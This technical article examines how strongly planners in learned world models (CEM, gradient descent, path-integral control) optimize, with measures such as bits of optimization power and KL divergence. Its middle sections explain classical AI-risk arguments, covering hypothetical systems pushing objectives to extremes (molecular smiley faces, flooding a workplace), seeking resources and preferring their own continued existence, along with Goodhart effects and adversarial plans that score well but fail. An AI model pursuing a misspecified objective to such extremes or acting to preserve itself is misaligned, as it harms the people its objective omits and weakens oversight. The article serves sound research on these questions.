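# How strongly planners in learned world models optimize: the cross-entropy method, path-integral control and gradient descent

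## Planning in a learned embedding space, and the perfect maximizer of the classical arguments

Planning with a learned world model is a method of choosing actions in robotics and artificial intelligence. A neural network learns from recorded experience how a scene changes when a robot acts in it. For a given task, a search procedure called the planner runs possible action sequences through the network, compares the predicted results with a goal, and gives the robot the best sequence. The method requires no training for that task, just a goal (usually a picture of the desired final scene) and some computing time.

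Planning with a model is much older than these networks. Control engineers were publishing on it for industrial processes by 1978, and it became known as model predictive control. Their models were usually equations for a particular plant. The newer models learn from images and predict the future in a compressed numerical code instead of in pixels.

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have long reasoned about an idealized planner, which finds the action that scores highest on its objective among everything it could do. They worry about what that action would be. The planners in robotics laboratories return a plan that scored well among the ones they tried. How far such a plan is from the highest-scoring one is an empirical question.

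### The planning loop

A latent world model has two parts. The encoder turns an observation, usually a camera image, into a vector of numbers called the latent. The predictor takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Most current latent world models follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Its starting hypothesis, according to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), is that future states are easier to predict in a learned representation than in the original observations. During training, the predicted latent has to match the encoder's latent for the actual next frame. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector would satisfy this requirement perfectly, but the model would be useless for planning because every plan would appear to succeed. Designers prevent this collapse by adding terms to the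 training objective or by starting from a pretrained encoder.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, and Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. The encoder converts the current image and the goal image into two latents. Call the goal latent $z_g$.
2. The planner proposes a plan $a$, a sequence of actions that covers the planning horizon.
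3. The predictor starts from the current latent and works through the plan one action at a time, with its own last prediction as the next input, until it arrives at a predicted final latent $\hat z(a)$.
4. The planner computes the predicted cost of the plan, the squared distance between $\hat z(a)$ and $z_g$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other plans, using the costs so far as a guide, until its search budget (the number of times it may query the model) runs out.
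6. The robot executes the first part of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

As a formula, the problem in steps 2 to 5 is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} C(a), \qquad C(a) = \lVert \hat z(a) - z_g \rVert^{2}.$$

During planning, the network's weights stay fixed and only the numbers in $a$ change. The formula defines $a^{*}$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but gives no method for finding it. Sampling planners, mainly the cross-entropy method, draw batches of random plans and concentrate on those with the lowest predicted cost, while gradient planners follow the slope of the cost back through the network. Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method and warn that it is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum when the cost surface has many separate valleys. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with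 Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that the procedure also does not guarantee a feasible plan.

The cost function varies between papers. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) sums the distance to the goal over every predicted step, whereas the formula above counts only the last. Its test task has two rooms with a door between them, and the best route can lead away from the goal at first. The summed cost beat the last-step cost by 8% on this task, even though it penalizes every detour, and the paper's best model reached the goal in 97% of trials.

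Step 6, called receding horizon, is to plan several steps ahead, execute only the first part, then replan from the new camera image. Replanning helps because prediction errors accumulate when each prediction feeds the next. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three tasks. When their planner executed a whole plan without replanning, it succeeded in 80% of trials in a maze, 74% in a room with a wall and a door, and 86% on Push-T, a benchmark in which a pusher must push a T-shaped block into a target pose. With replanning, the success rates rose to 98%, 96% and 90%. Their main results use 50 trials per task, so the gain on Push-T is probably two trials, but the other two gains are large. Replanning presumably compensates for a weak search as well as a weak model, since a mediocre first plan that moves the block roughly the right way leaves an easier problem for the second.

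How much of each plan to execute is a design choice. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* executes one action and then replans. Maes and colleagues execute the entire 25-step plan. In three of their four tasks an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the planner makes at most two plans per episode.

### The world models

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel (LeWM) are at opposite ends of the range. DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, an image network pretrained on well over a hundred million pictures. Zhou and colleagues keep its weights frozen and train only a predictor, on recorded trajectories with no task information. DINOv2 divides the image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, so computing the predicted cost involves comparing about 75,000 numbers at a time. Maes and colleagues train LeWM's encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. The model has about 15 million parameters in all and represents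 the image as a single vector of 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM in their comparison.

Terver, Yang and colleagues use the name JEPA-WM for a family of models, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, that learn their dynamics only by predicting latents, without reconstructing images or predicting rewards. They varied the encoder, the predictor, the training and the planner one component at a time and combined the best choices into a model that outperformed both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from far more video than the rest of the family. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, its encoder trained on over a million hours of internet video. The action-conditioned version (hence "AC") then needed fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to plan for real Franka arms, a common research robot, without training on any specific task.

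TD-MPC2 is trained with rewards, numbers that grade how well a task is going, and its planner maximizes the predicted sum of future rewards instead of approaching a goal image. Zhou and colleagues trained it without rewards to compare it with DINO-WM on the same data, and it failed every trial on four tasks. Because TD-MPC2 is designed to learn from rewards, this result is poor evidence about how it performs in normal use.

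### Fifty numbers

In the standard two-dimensional tasks, the planner searches a small space. An action in Push-T is two numbers, one for each direction in the plane. The predictor in LeWM takes a block of five consecutive actions and predicts the frame after the fifth. A plan covers five blocks, so it has 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 numbers and spans 25 environment steps.

A plan consists of fifty numbers, far fewer than the 15 million weights of the network that scores it, but still far too many for an exhaustive search. With only ten settings per number there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible plans, and Maes and colleagues allow their planner to try at most 9,000 before it must choose one.

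The space is small in another way, because every point in it is just a path that a pusher takes across a table for 25 steps. The tests also keep the goal within reach. Zhou and colleagues pick Push-T targets that are feasible within 25 steps. Maes and colleagues take the start and the goal from the same recorded episode, so the recorded actions are a plan that works. In the tasks whose settings they spell out, the goal comes 25 steps after the start. A plan's true cost is the distance to the goal latent, measured on what happens when the robot executes the plan. In these tests some plan with a true cost close to zero always exists, so a planner that fails has missed it.

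### The perfect maximizer

The classical argument about AI and extreme outcomes starts from a planner with none of these limits. Stuart Russell (2014) gives a short version in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In the same account, which is on the AI Impacts wiki, he adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

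Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, later called the target of the argument the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. One of his examples is a system that receives a cost function and a goal and finds the least-cost sequence of actions leading there. The formula for $a^{*}$ describes this system, provided it actually finds the least-cost sequence. He argues that a highly competent machine, combined with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough for catastrophe.

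Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, a text on AI risk last edited in 2016, uses an example to show why the best-scoring option should be extreme and not merely odd. The researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the true maximum would be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Smaller faces use less matter, so more of them can be made from the same amount. Since the objective depends only on the number of faces, its maximum makes each one as small as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider class of such failures perverse instantiation.

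In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because more water scores higher. He then tries repairs, but each one moves the maximum to another extreme. If the machine is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines that do the carrying. If any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water gets full marks, the machine still refills it over and over, because that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

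The argument has four premises, which its authors do not always keep apart:

1. The search comes close to the true optimum of the objective.
2. The options are wide enough to include extreme ones.
3. The horizon is long enough for extreme measures to pay off.
4. The objective is wrong at the extremes, so that its best score goes to outcomes people would reject.

Yudkowsky needs only a weak form of the first premise. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold can still end up with an extreme one if a single stage of its reasoning, such as proposing candidates, maximizes something.

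The second makes the danger grow with ability. *Edge instantiation* treats the problem as much less severe for agents that are not advanced, because they may have only ordinary options. *Unforeseen maximum*, from the AI alignment wiki Arbital, adds that people are surprised partly because they look for good, normal options and so tend to overlook the strange ones that a wider search would consider.

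Russell's point about resources depends on the third premise. Gathering resources takes effort now and helps later, but a planner that looks 25 steps ahead and scores only the last latent gives no weight to benefits that come after that. Flooding a workplace takes less time, so the short horizon does less to rule it out.

The fourth would fail if human values were simple enough to write down in full, because the highest-scoring outcome would then be what people want. Even for incomplete objectives, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions Russell's claim when the objective needs only plausible values of its variables and no maximum, and *AGI is likely to be cautious* questions it when the machine knows its environment imperfectly.

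Goal-image planners give a real example of a variable that the objective omits. Maes and colleagues trained small networks (probes) to read physical quantities from LeWM's latents on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The probes recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 between the estimated and real values, but hardly recovered its rotation (0.21, against 0.92 for DINO-WM). In Russell's terms, rotation is one of the variables on which the objective scarcely depends, so a plan that leaves the gripper twisted should score about the same as one that leaves it straight. The search would push the rotation to an extreme only if twisting the gripper happened to bring the cube nearer to its goal, a trade-off of the kind the smiley faces had. Otherwise it leaves the rotation wherever the plan put it.

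### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The fourth premise is a specific case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The law covers several mechanisms, and a stronger search affects two of them quite differently.

An invented example shows both. A planner has to slide a puck to a mark. Across its candidate plans, the actual miss is normally distributed with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The model's prediction of the miss has an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The planner picks the candidate with the smallest predicted miss. With 10 candidates, the chosen plan has an average predicted miss of about 15.7 cm and an average actual miss of 17.8 cm. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 10.8 cm and 15.4 cm. Because the two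 standard deviations are equal, on average half of the predicted improvement over the 20 cm mean comes from prediction error that happened to favour the chosen plan. This regressional effect makes the planner's forecast too optimistic, but more search still gives a better result.

Now suppose one candidate in 20,000 is a push far harder than any in the training data. The model extrapolates from gentle pushes and predicts a perfect hit, but the puck actually flies off the table and lands 60 cm from the mark. A search over 10 candidates almost never includes such a push. A search over 1,000 includes one in about 5% of decisions, and a search over 100,000 in more than 99%. Any search that includes one picks it, because no ordinary plan has a predicted miss near zero. This is the extremal effect, in which better scores go with better results in the ordinary range but not outside it. Making the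 search somewhat stronger therefore improves results, but making it much stronger makes them far worse.

The classical argument depends on the extremal effect, because regression alone, in the example, only produces plans that turn out worse than predicted. The error in the example is in the prediction, whereas Russell and Yudkowsky are mostly concerned with errors in the objective. For a planner in latent space, the predicted cost combines both, because it includes the predictor's mistakes and omits whatever the encoder leaves out.

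### The planner against its own score, and the score against reality

The optimality gap is the difference between the predicted cost a planner reaches and the lowest predicted cost that any plan could reach. For the perfect maximizer, it is zero. A second comparison is between a plan's predicted cost and its true cost, especially for the plans that the search ends up preferring.

A planner's success rate depends on both its search method and its model. Zhou and colleagues changed only the search method, keeping the same DINO-WM model and cost function, and got 86% on Push-T with the cross-entropy method and 28% with gradient descent, both without replanning. In a separate test, they improved the model by training it on more data, and success on Push-T rose from 8% with 200 recorded trajectories to 92% with 18,500.

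Even the first result doesn't show whether the search or the scoring failed. In a search failure, gradient descent would have stopped at plans with a high predicted cost and never tried a working plan that the model favoured. In a scoring failure, it would have found plans with a very low predicted cost that failed on the table, so the predicted cost ranked a failing plan at least as good as a working one. More search can fix a search failure, but it can make scoring failures more frequent. Telling them apart requires the predicted and true costs of the same plans. Measuring the optimality gap also requires an estimate of the lowest possible predicted cost, which in practice nobody can compute exactly, even for a plan of 50 numbers.

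## How to measure the strength of a search

The number of queries a planner makes is the easiest measure to report, but it is a poor measure of search strength. Two planners can each evaluate 9,000 plans and return very different ones if one samples at random and the other uses each batch to decide where to sample next. Three other measures take the result into account: how improbable the plan's score would be under random sampling, how far the planner's choices have moved from random sampling, and how far the score is from the best possible one.

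### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky defined optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His definition needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a probability distribution that describes what would happen without any optimization. Add up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and take the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. For a planner, the natural ordering is by predicted cost $C$, and the natural base distribution $p$ is the proposal distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates:

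$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = -\log_2 \Pr_{a' \sim p}\left[\,C(a') \le C(a)\,\right].$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such definitions, gives the example of getting the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a quarter of the total, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimization. Random sampling matches a 20-bit result about once in a million tries.

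The measured strength of a search also depends on whether plans are ranked by predicted or true cost. An adversarial plan, which the model predicts will reach the goal but which fails when executed, can have 60 bits of optimization by predicted cost and less than one bit by true cost.

Since the definition uses only the order of outcomes, it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Second place out of three counts the same whether it is almost as good as first or barely better than last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes fixing this by weighting outcomes by their value relative to the worst one. This fails because adding a bad enough outcome with zero probability makes any optimizer's measured power arbitrarily small.

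If a planner draws $N$ plans independently and keeps the one that scores best, that plan typically lands in the best $1/N$ of the distribution, so the search has a strength of about $\log_2 N$ bits. With 9,000 draws that is 13.1 bits. The actual figure varies a little between runs and averages 14.0 bits, but the chance of reaching 20 bits is below 1%. Doubling the number of draws adds one bit.

### Divergence from the base distribution

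The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. If a planner faces the same decision many times with different random seeds, the plans it returns follow some distribution $\pi$. Its divergence from the base distribution is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right],$$

the average logarithm of how much likelier the planner has made the plans it returns. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

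For the best of $N$ draws the divergence has a closed form. Let $u$ be the share of the base distribution that scores at least as well as a certain plan. That plan wins only if the other $N-1$ draws all score worse, which happens with probability $(1-u)^{N-1}$, and it can turn up as any one of the $N$ draws. Selection therefore makes it $N(1-u)^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. The average of the logarithm comes to

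$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which for 9,000 draws is 8.1 nats, or 11.7 bits. The same expression shows that no plan becomes more than $N$ times as likely, and quantilizers, agents that sample at random from the best fraction of a base distribution, have a limit of the same kind.

The formula is common in work on language models, where a program draws $n$ answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As $n$ grows, the formula's value rises without limit, but the divergence never exceeds one bit. The bound is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. Samples from a Gaussian over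 50 continuous numbers practically never repeat, so 8.1 nats is the right figure for random search over plans, barring ties in cost.

The divergence depends heavily on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence of the base distribution from the best-of-$n$ distribution, at $n - 1 - \ln n$. For 9,000 draws this bound is about 8,990 nats, because the selection would almost never return an ordinary random plan.

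A more serious defect is that the divergence counts every change, useful or not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against a learned reward, once with reinforcement learning and once with best-of-$n$ sampling. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence for a comparable effect. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, since changes that don't affect the reward also increase it.

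Planning can also add divergence without improving the plan. Suppose that 25 of a plan's 50 numbers have no effect on the predicted cost, and that the planner narrows its proposal for them from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1. This adds about 65 bits of divergence and improves nothing. A planner that ignores the goal and always returns the same plan has infinite divergence from any continuous base distribution, but its optimization power depends only on how well that plan happens to score.

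### Thirty rounds of selection

Real planners seldom use 9,000 queries for independent draws. According to *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), the released planner for DINO-WM and LeWM uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 plans from a Gaussian, refits the Gaussian to the 30 plans with the lowest cost (the elites), and repeats this for 30 rounds. It then returns the mean of the last Gaussian.

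Keeping the best tenth of plans would apply $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits of selection per round, or 99.7 bits over 30 rounds, if every round sampled from the original proposal distribution restricted to plans at least as good as the previous round's cutoff. Each round would then keep a tenth of the remaining probability, leaving $10^{-30}$ of the original distribution after 30 rounds.

A Gaussian refit does not reproduce the distribution of the elites, so the real figure can be much lower. If half the elites go through a door on the left and half through a door on the right, their mean runs into the wall between the doors. The new Gaussian is then centred on a plan that may be worse than any of the elites.

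The nominal count also depends on settings that have little to do with strength. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner with the same 9,000 evaluations but only 10 elites, which has a nominal count of 147 bits. Keeping a single elite would raise the count to 247 bits, but the refitted Gaussian would have no width, so the search would end after one round. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) includes a test that multiplies both the candidates and the elites by ten, which leaves the nominal count unchanged even though the planner makes ten times as many queries.

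The real figure can also be much higher, because averaging the elites does something that selection alone cannot. Take a standard normal proposal over 50 numbers and a target that differs from its centre by 1 in every number, and let the cost be the squared distance to the target. A calculation for one round of 300 samples gives these approximate root-mean-square errors per number:

| Plan | Error |
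|---|---|
| Best of the 300 samples | 1.07 |
| Centre of the proposal | 1.00 |
| Mean of the 30 elites | 0.82 |

The best sample is worse than the centre of the proposal, which involves no search, because each sample has random scatter in 50 directions. Averaging the elites cancels most of this scatter and leaves their shared shift towards the target. A random draw does as well as this average with a probability of roughly $2^{-22}$, so one round produces about 22 bits, compared with a nominal count of 3.3. About 12 of the 22 bits require no search, because only about one random draw in 3,400 does as well as the centre.

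Executing the mean of the elites is also risky because, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, the planner never scores it. Jia and colleagues therefore distinguish the final mean from the candidate with the lowest predicted cost in the last round. The two have different predicted costs and hence different optimization power, even though they come from the same search.

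### Why the length of the plan matters

The number of bits a task demands grows quickly with the number of variables. Put the target at the centre of a standard normal proposal, the most favourable place for random sampling, and ask for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. For a plan of 50 numbers, the sum of the squared errors must then be at most $50 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. That sum follows a chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which gives a probability of about $2^{-134}$. Shorter plans are far easier to hit:

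| Numbers in the plan | Random plans that are close enough | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 400 million | 28.6 |
| 50 | 1 in $2 \times 10^{40}$ | 134 |

When a plan consists of four numbers, 9,000 random draws contain a good enough plan 83% of the time. With ten numbers, they almost never do. With fifty, the best of 9,000 draws has an error of about 0.65, compared with about 1 for a single draw, and a hundred times as many draws would reduce the error only to 0.56.

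An adaptive search can do far better if the cost slopes towards the target. The elites then tend to be nearer the target than the other samples, so refitting to them moves the proposal closer for the next round. If the cost is flat everywhere except within 0.1 of the target, the elites are an arbitrary tenth of the samples and provide no information about its location. When such a target could lie anywhere, no way of choosing 9,000 queries gives a realistic chance of finding it. Reaching the target counts as 134 bits either way. Predicted costs in latent space presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, and a wall with a door can make the cost slope towards the wrong place.

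Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this objection in the comments. One gave the example of finding a string of ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ. Only all ones and all zeros qualify, so a solution counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can produce it. A pleasant song stored as an audio file is much harder to write but counts as fewer bits of optimization, because far more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform sequence really would be harder to find than the song for a process that tries random solutions against a black-box tester.

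A sampling planner gets only a score for each plan it tries, while a gradient planner also gets the slope of that score. Optimization power describes the result of a search, and one commenter suggested calling the work needed to reach it "effort". Either can be high when the other is low, so a measurement of optimization power in bits should be reported with the number of queries the planner used.

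### The optimality gap

The optimality gap depends only on the cost function, the plan and the set of allowed plans, so it needs no base distribution. The lowest possible predicted cost is unknown in practice, but if a plan known to work has a lower predicted cost than the planner's result, the difference is a lower bound on the gap. On one Push-T problem, Jia and colleagues scored the expert's action sequence with the planner's cost function and got 0.091. The best of 900 candidates they had recorded from the search had a predicted cost of 0.33, so the gap for those candidates was at least 0.24.

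Running the same planner for longer gives another lower bound on the gap. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, continued search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on three tasks, so the gap of the early plans was at least 97% of their cost. Neither method can show that a gap is small, because a better plan may exist that neither the expert nor the longer search found.

Gaps from different models are also hard to compare, because each encoder has its own distance scale. A small gap indicates a good plan only if the predicted cost is accurate, and in the puck example it was wrong for the hardest push. Limiting actions to the range of the training data would rule out such a push, but it would also change the optimum and therefore the gap.

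A planner can have many bits of optimization power and still have a large gap. Suppose the costs in the Push-T example formed two separate valleys and the planner had reached the bottom of the worse one, at 0.33. Only plans in the other valley would be as good or better. If the part of that valley below 0.33 held $2^{-100}$ of the proposal distribution's probability, the planner would have 100 bits of optimization power and a gap of 0.24. More rounds would not help, because the proposal would already have narrowed around the bottom of the worse valley.

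Even in a single smooth valley, bits are a poor measure of how close a plan is to the optimum. In the example with 50 numbers and the target at the centre, halving the error adds about 50 bits, one for each number. A plan with 85 bits has an error of 0.2, and a plan with 134 bits has an error of 0.1. The exact optimum has infinitely many bits, so no bit count is high enough to show that a search has nearly finished. But if half of all plans are equally good and none is better, a planner needs only one bit to reach the optimum.

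### The choice of base distribution

Optimization power and KL divergence are both relative to a base distribution, and several distributions in a planner could serve as that base. In the 50-number example, moving the target from the centre of the proposal to a point 1 away in every number raises the bits needed for the same accuracy from 134 to about 170.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, the base distribution can change during a task. At the first step of an episode, the planner draws actions from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. At later steps, it centres the Gaussian on the previous solution, moved forward by one block. A plan much like the previous one has few bits relative to this later Gaussian, but it may have a great many relative to the first, most of them from the search at earlier steps.

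The first proposal doesn't represent ordinary behaviour either. With a standard deviation of one, clipping puts almost a third of the sampled numbers exactly on a limit. Undirected sampling from this proposal therefore makes a robot jerk constantly at full strength and rarely move in a calm, competent way.

Recorded behaviour can replace the Gaussian as the base from which a search's strength is measured. Zhang and Li tested both bases on MetaWorld reach-wall, a simulated task in which a robot arm must reach a point past a wall. No candidate from the planner's first or last round succeeded within the planning horizon. In 26% of the episodes, at least one of 64 windows of recorded actions succeeded. In those episodes, success was only about six bits away from recorded behaviour but much further from the Gaussian.

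A claim that a planner exerts 100 bits of optimization has no definite meaning until the default distribution, or base, is named. The same planner can score high against a base of jerky robot motions and low against the way people usually move the arm. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem of measuring optimization. That is a fair complaint about absolute figures but too pessimistic for comparing two planners on the same task, since their plans rank in the same order by predicted cost under any fixed base.

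## Sampling planners: the cross-entropy method and path-integral control

Sampling planners differ in how they use the predicted costs of one batch of plans to choose the next. The cross-entropy method (CEM), the standard planner for DINO-WM, LeWM and V-JEPA 2-AC, keeps only the best plans from each batch. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), in its basic form, keeps every plan and gives less weight to those with higher costs.

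### One round of the cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein published CEM in 1999 as a general optimization method. For a plan of $D$ numbers, the planner keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and these make up its proposal distribution. The usual starting values are 0 for every mean and 1 for every standard deviation. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, write out round $i$ in its common form:

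1. Draw $N$ candidates from the proposal and clip every number to its allowed range:
$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{clip}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \odot \epsilon_{i,j}), \qquad \epsilon_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$
where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number.
2. Compute the predicted cost $C(a_{i,j})$ of every candidate with the world model.
3. Keep the $K$ candidates with the lowest cost. These are the elites, $E_i$.
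4. Refit the proposal to the elites, with a minimum width $\sigma_{\min}$:
$$\mu_{i+1} = \mathrm{mean}(E_i), \qquad \sigma_{i+1} = \max\{\mathrm{sd}(E_i),\, \sigma_{\min}\}.$$

The planner released for DINO-WM and LeWM returns the last mean, whereas Cai and colleagues return the best-scoring candidate from any round, so their planner cannot lose a good plan once it has tried it. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) add the current mean to every batch of candidates. Every mean then gets a score except the last one, which their planner returns.

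The method's name comes from step 4, the refit. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a maximum-likelihood fit. Of all Gaussians that treat the numbers as independent, it picks the one under which the elites are most probable, which is also the one with the lowest cross-entropy relative to them.

Because the Gaussian treats the numbers as independent, it can't represent how one move should depend on another. Suppose a good plan needs its first two moves to add up to 10 cm. The elites will include pairs such as 2 and 8, or 7 and 3. The refitted Gaussian draws the two moves separately, so it also produces 2 and 3, or 7 and 8. The planner gets rid of these bad pairs only by narrowing the distributions of both moves until it has settled on one particular pair.

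### Variance collapse

The proposal narrows because the elites vary less than the samples they come from. For example, when a plan is a single number, the cost falls steadily as that number grows, and the planner keeps the best tenth of many samples, the mean of the elites is 1.75 standard deviations above the old mean, and their standard deviation is 0.41 times the old one. Each round therefore moves the mean 0.41 times as far as the round before, and the steps add up to about 3 of the original standard deviations. The search stops there, even if the cost would keep falling.

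The collapse is slower when the plan has more numbers. If 50 numbers contribute equally to the slope and the planner keeps 30 elites out of 300, each mean moves by about a quarter of a standard deviation per round, while the width shrinks by only 2 or 3%. After 30 rounds, each mean has moved about five of the original standard deviations, unless the limits on the actions stop it first. Each number in a long plan can therefore move further from ordinary behaviour than each number in a short one.

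The proposal also narrows for numbers that have no effect on the cost. The variance of $K$ samples around their own mean is on average $(K-1)/K$ of the variance they came from. Over 30 rounds, an irrelevant number therefore keeps about 36% of its variance with 30 elites and about 4% with 10. Its mean drifts at random, but the squared drift and the variance add up to the same total on average in every round, so the drift rarely carries the number far beyond the range of the first proposal. CEM thus leaves a variable that has no effect at all on the predicted cost at an arbitrary but ordinary value, not at the extreme that Russell feared, however many rounds it runs.

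When a cost surface has several valleys, the one the planner settles in depends on how many candidates land in each valley as well as on how deep each one is. Suppose 60 of the first 300 candidates fall in a broad valley whose lowest predicted cost is 0.4, and two fall in a narrow valley with costs near 0.2. The 30 elites are those two and 28 of the 60, so the new mean lies near the middle of the broad valley. The next round samples mostly around that mean, and the broad valley supplies an even larger share of the elites. Once the proposal is so narrow that the other valley is ten standard deviations away, only about one sample in 10<sup>23</sup> reaches it. A planner that returns the last mean ends up at a cost of 0.4. One that keeps its lowest-cost candidate returns the plan it found at 0.2 in the first round, although it never improved on that plan.

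This all-or-nothing pattern appears in logs from real searches. Gao, Han and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the true dynamics and found that in most failed episodes, no logged population contained a candidate that reached the goal. When a population did contain such candidates, they made up about 93 to 95% of it.

The minimum width in step 4 delays the collapse. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues set it to 0.05, with a starting width of 0.35. At the minimum width, the planner can still adjust a plan but can't jump to a distant valley. Momentum, which mixes the refitted mean and width with the old ones, is another remedy. The CEM planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026), which searches in the feature space of V-JEPA, has separate momentum settings for the mean and the width.

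### Budgets and iCEM

Gao, Han and colleagues use the released planner's budget of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, with 30 elites, as do Couso Coddou and colleagues. By the calculation above, a planner that keeps only 10 elites, like that of Jia and colleagues, settles much sooner on values for numbers that do not matter.

*V-JEPA 2* plans each robot action by evaluating 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. These 8,000 queries take 16 seconds on one graphics card, or about 2 milliseconds each. The same paper tested planning with Cosmos, a diffusion model that generates video. With only 80 candidates per round, it needed 4 minutes per action, or 0.3 seconds per query. A planner can evaluate thousands of candidates per action only because predicting a latent takes much less computation than generating a picture.

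The designers also restricted each candidate action to about 13 cm of movement, since the model had seen few larger ones. They plotted the cost surface for one reaching task, and within this range it was smooth and roughly bowl-shaped. Its lowest point lay at about half the length of the correct movement, so even a perfect search would have moved the arm only about half as far as it should, and the next replanning step would have had to cover the rest.

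Cristina Pinneri and colleagues introduced a variant called iCEM to make better use of each sample. It mainly replaces independent noise with noise that is correlated over time and carries some elites over into later rounds. Independent noise makes a plan jerk back and forth, so most of the movement cancels. If each of 25 steps has a standard deviation of 1, independent steps carry the pusher a distance of about 5, but 25 equal steps carry it five times as far. In the settings of Couso Coddou and colleagues, the power of the noise falls with the square of its frequency, so slow swings dominate. Their iCEM also reuses 5 elites per round and moves the mean and variance only 90% of the way to the refitted values.

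### Replacing one set of elites

In CEM, the model's ranking of plans determines where the planner samples next in every round before the last, and which plan it returns at the end. Cai and colleagues corrected the ranking once to test how much damage a bad ranking does when it guides sampling.

The experiment used two simulated bodies, a two-legged Walker and a running Cheetah, and trained a separate model and starting policy for each of six random seeds per body, giving 12 units. The planner drew 256 candidates for a 15-step plan, kept 32 elites and ran for four rounds. After the first batch, the search split into two branches. One refitted its proposal to the 32 candidates that the model ranked best. The other refitted to the 32 that were truly best, which the experimenters identified by restoring the simulator to the same state and executing all 256 plans. From the second round on, both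 branches used the same model for every ranking and the same random numbers for sampling.

The branch with the true elites ended with a plan of lower real cost in all 12 units. Cai and colleagues measured the improvement relative to the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real cost in the first batch. The average improvement was 0.33 of this gap on Walker and 0.77 on Cheetah.

Six of the 12 units were held out and run only after the procedure and outcome measure were fixed. If the correction made no difference, the chance of all six favoring it would be 1 in 64. In several held-out units, the corrected branch was behind after the next round and pulled ahead only later, which fits the idea that the first refit matters because it affects where later samples are drawn.

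The size of the effect probably does not carry over to better models, because Cai and colleagues' models ranked candidates so poorly that there was a lot to correct. By the last round, the models put two candidates in the right order 50.3% of the time on Walker and 52.3% on Cheetah, where guessing would give 50%. These rates are averages over four kinds of model, of which the experiment used one. Cai and colleagues chose that kind partly because its errors seemed worst on the candidates its own search produced, though they did so without seeing the results of the correction.

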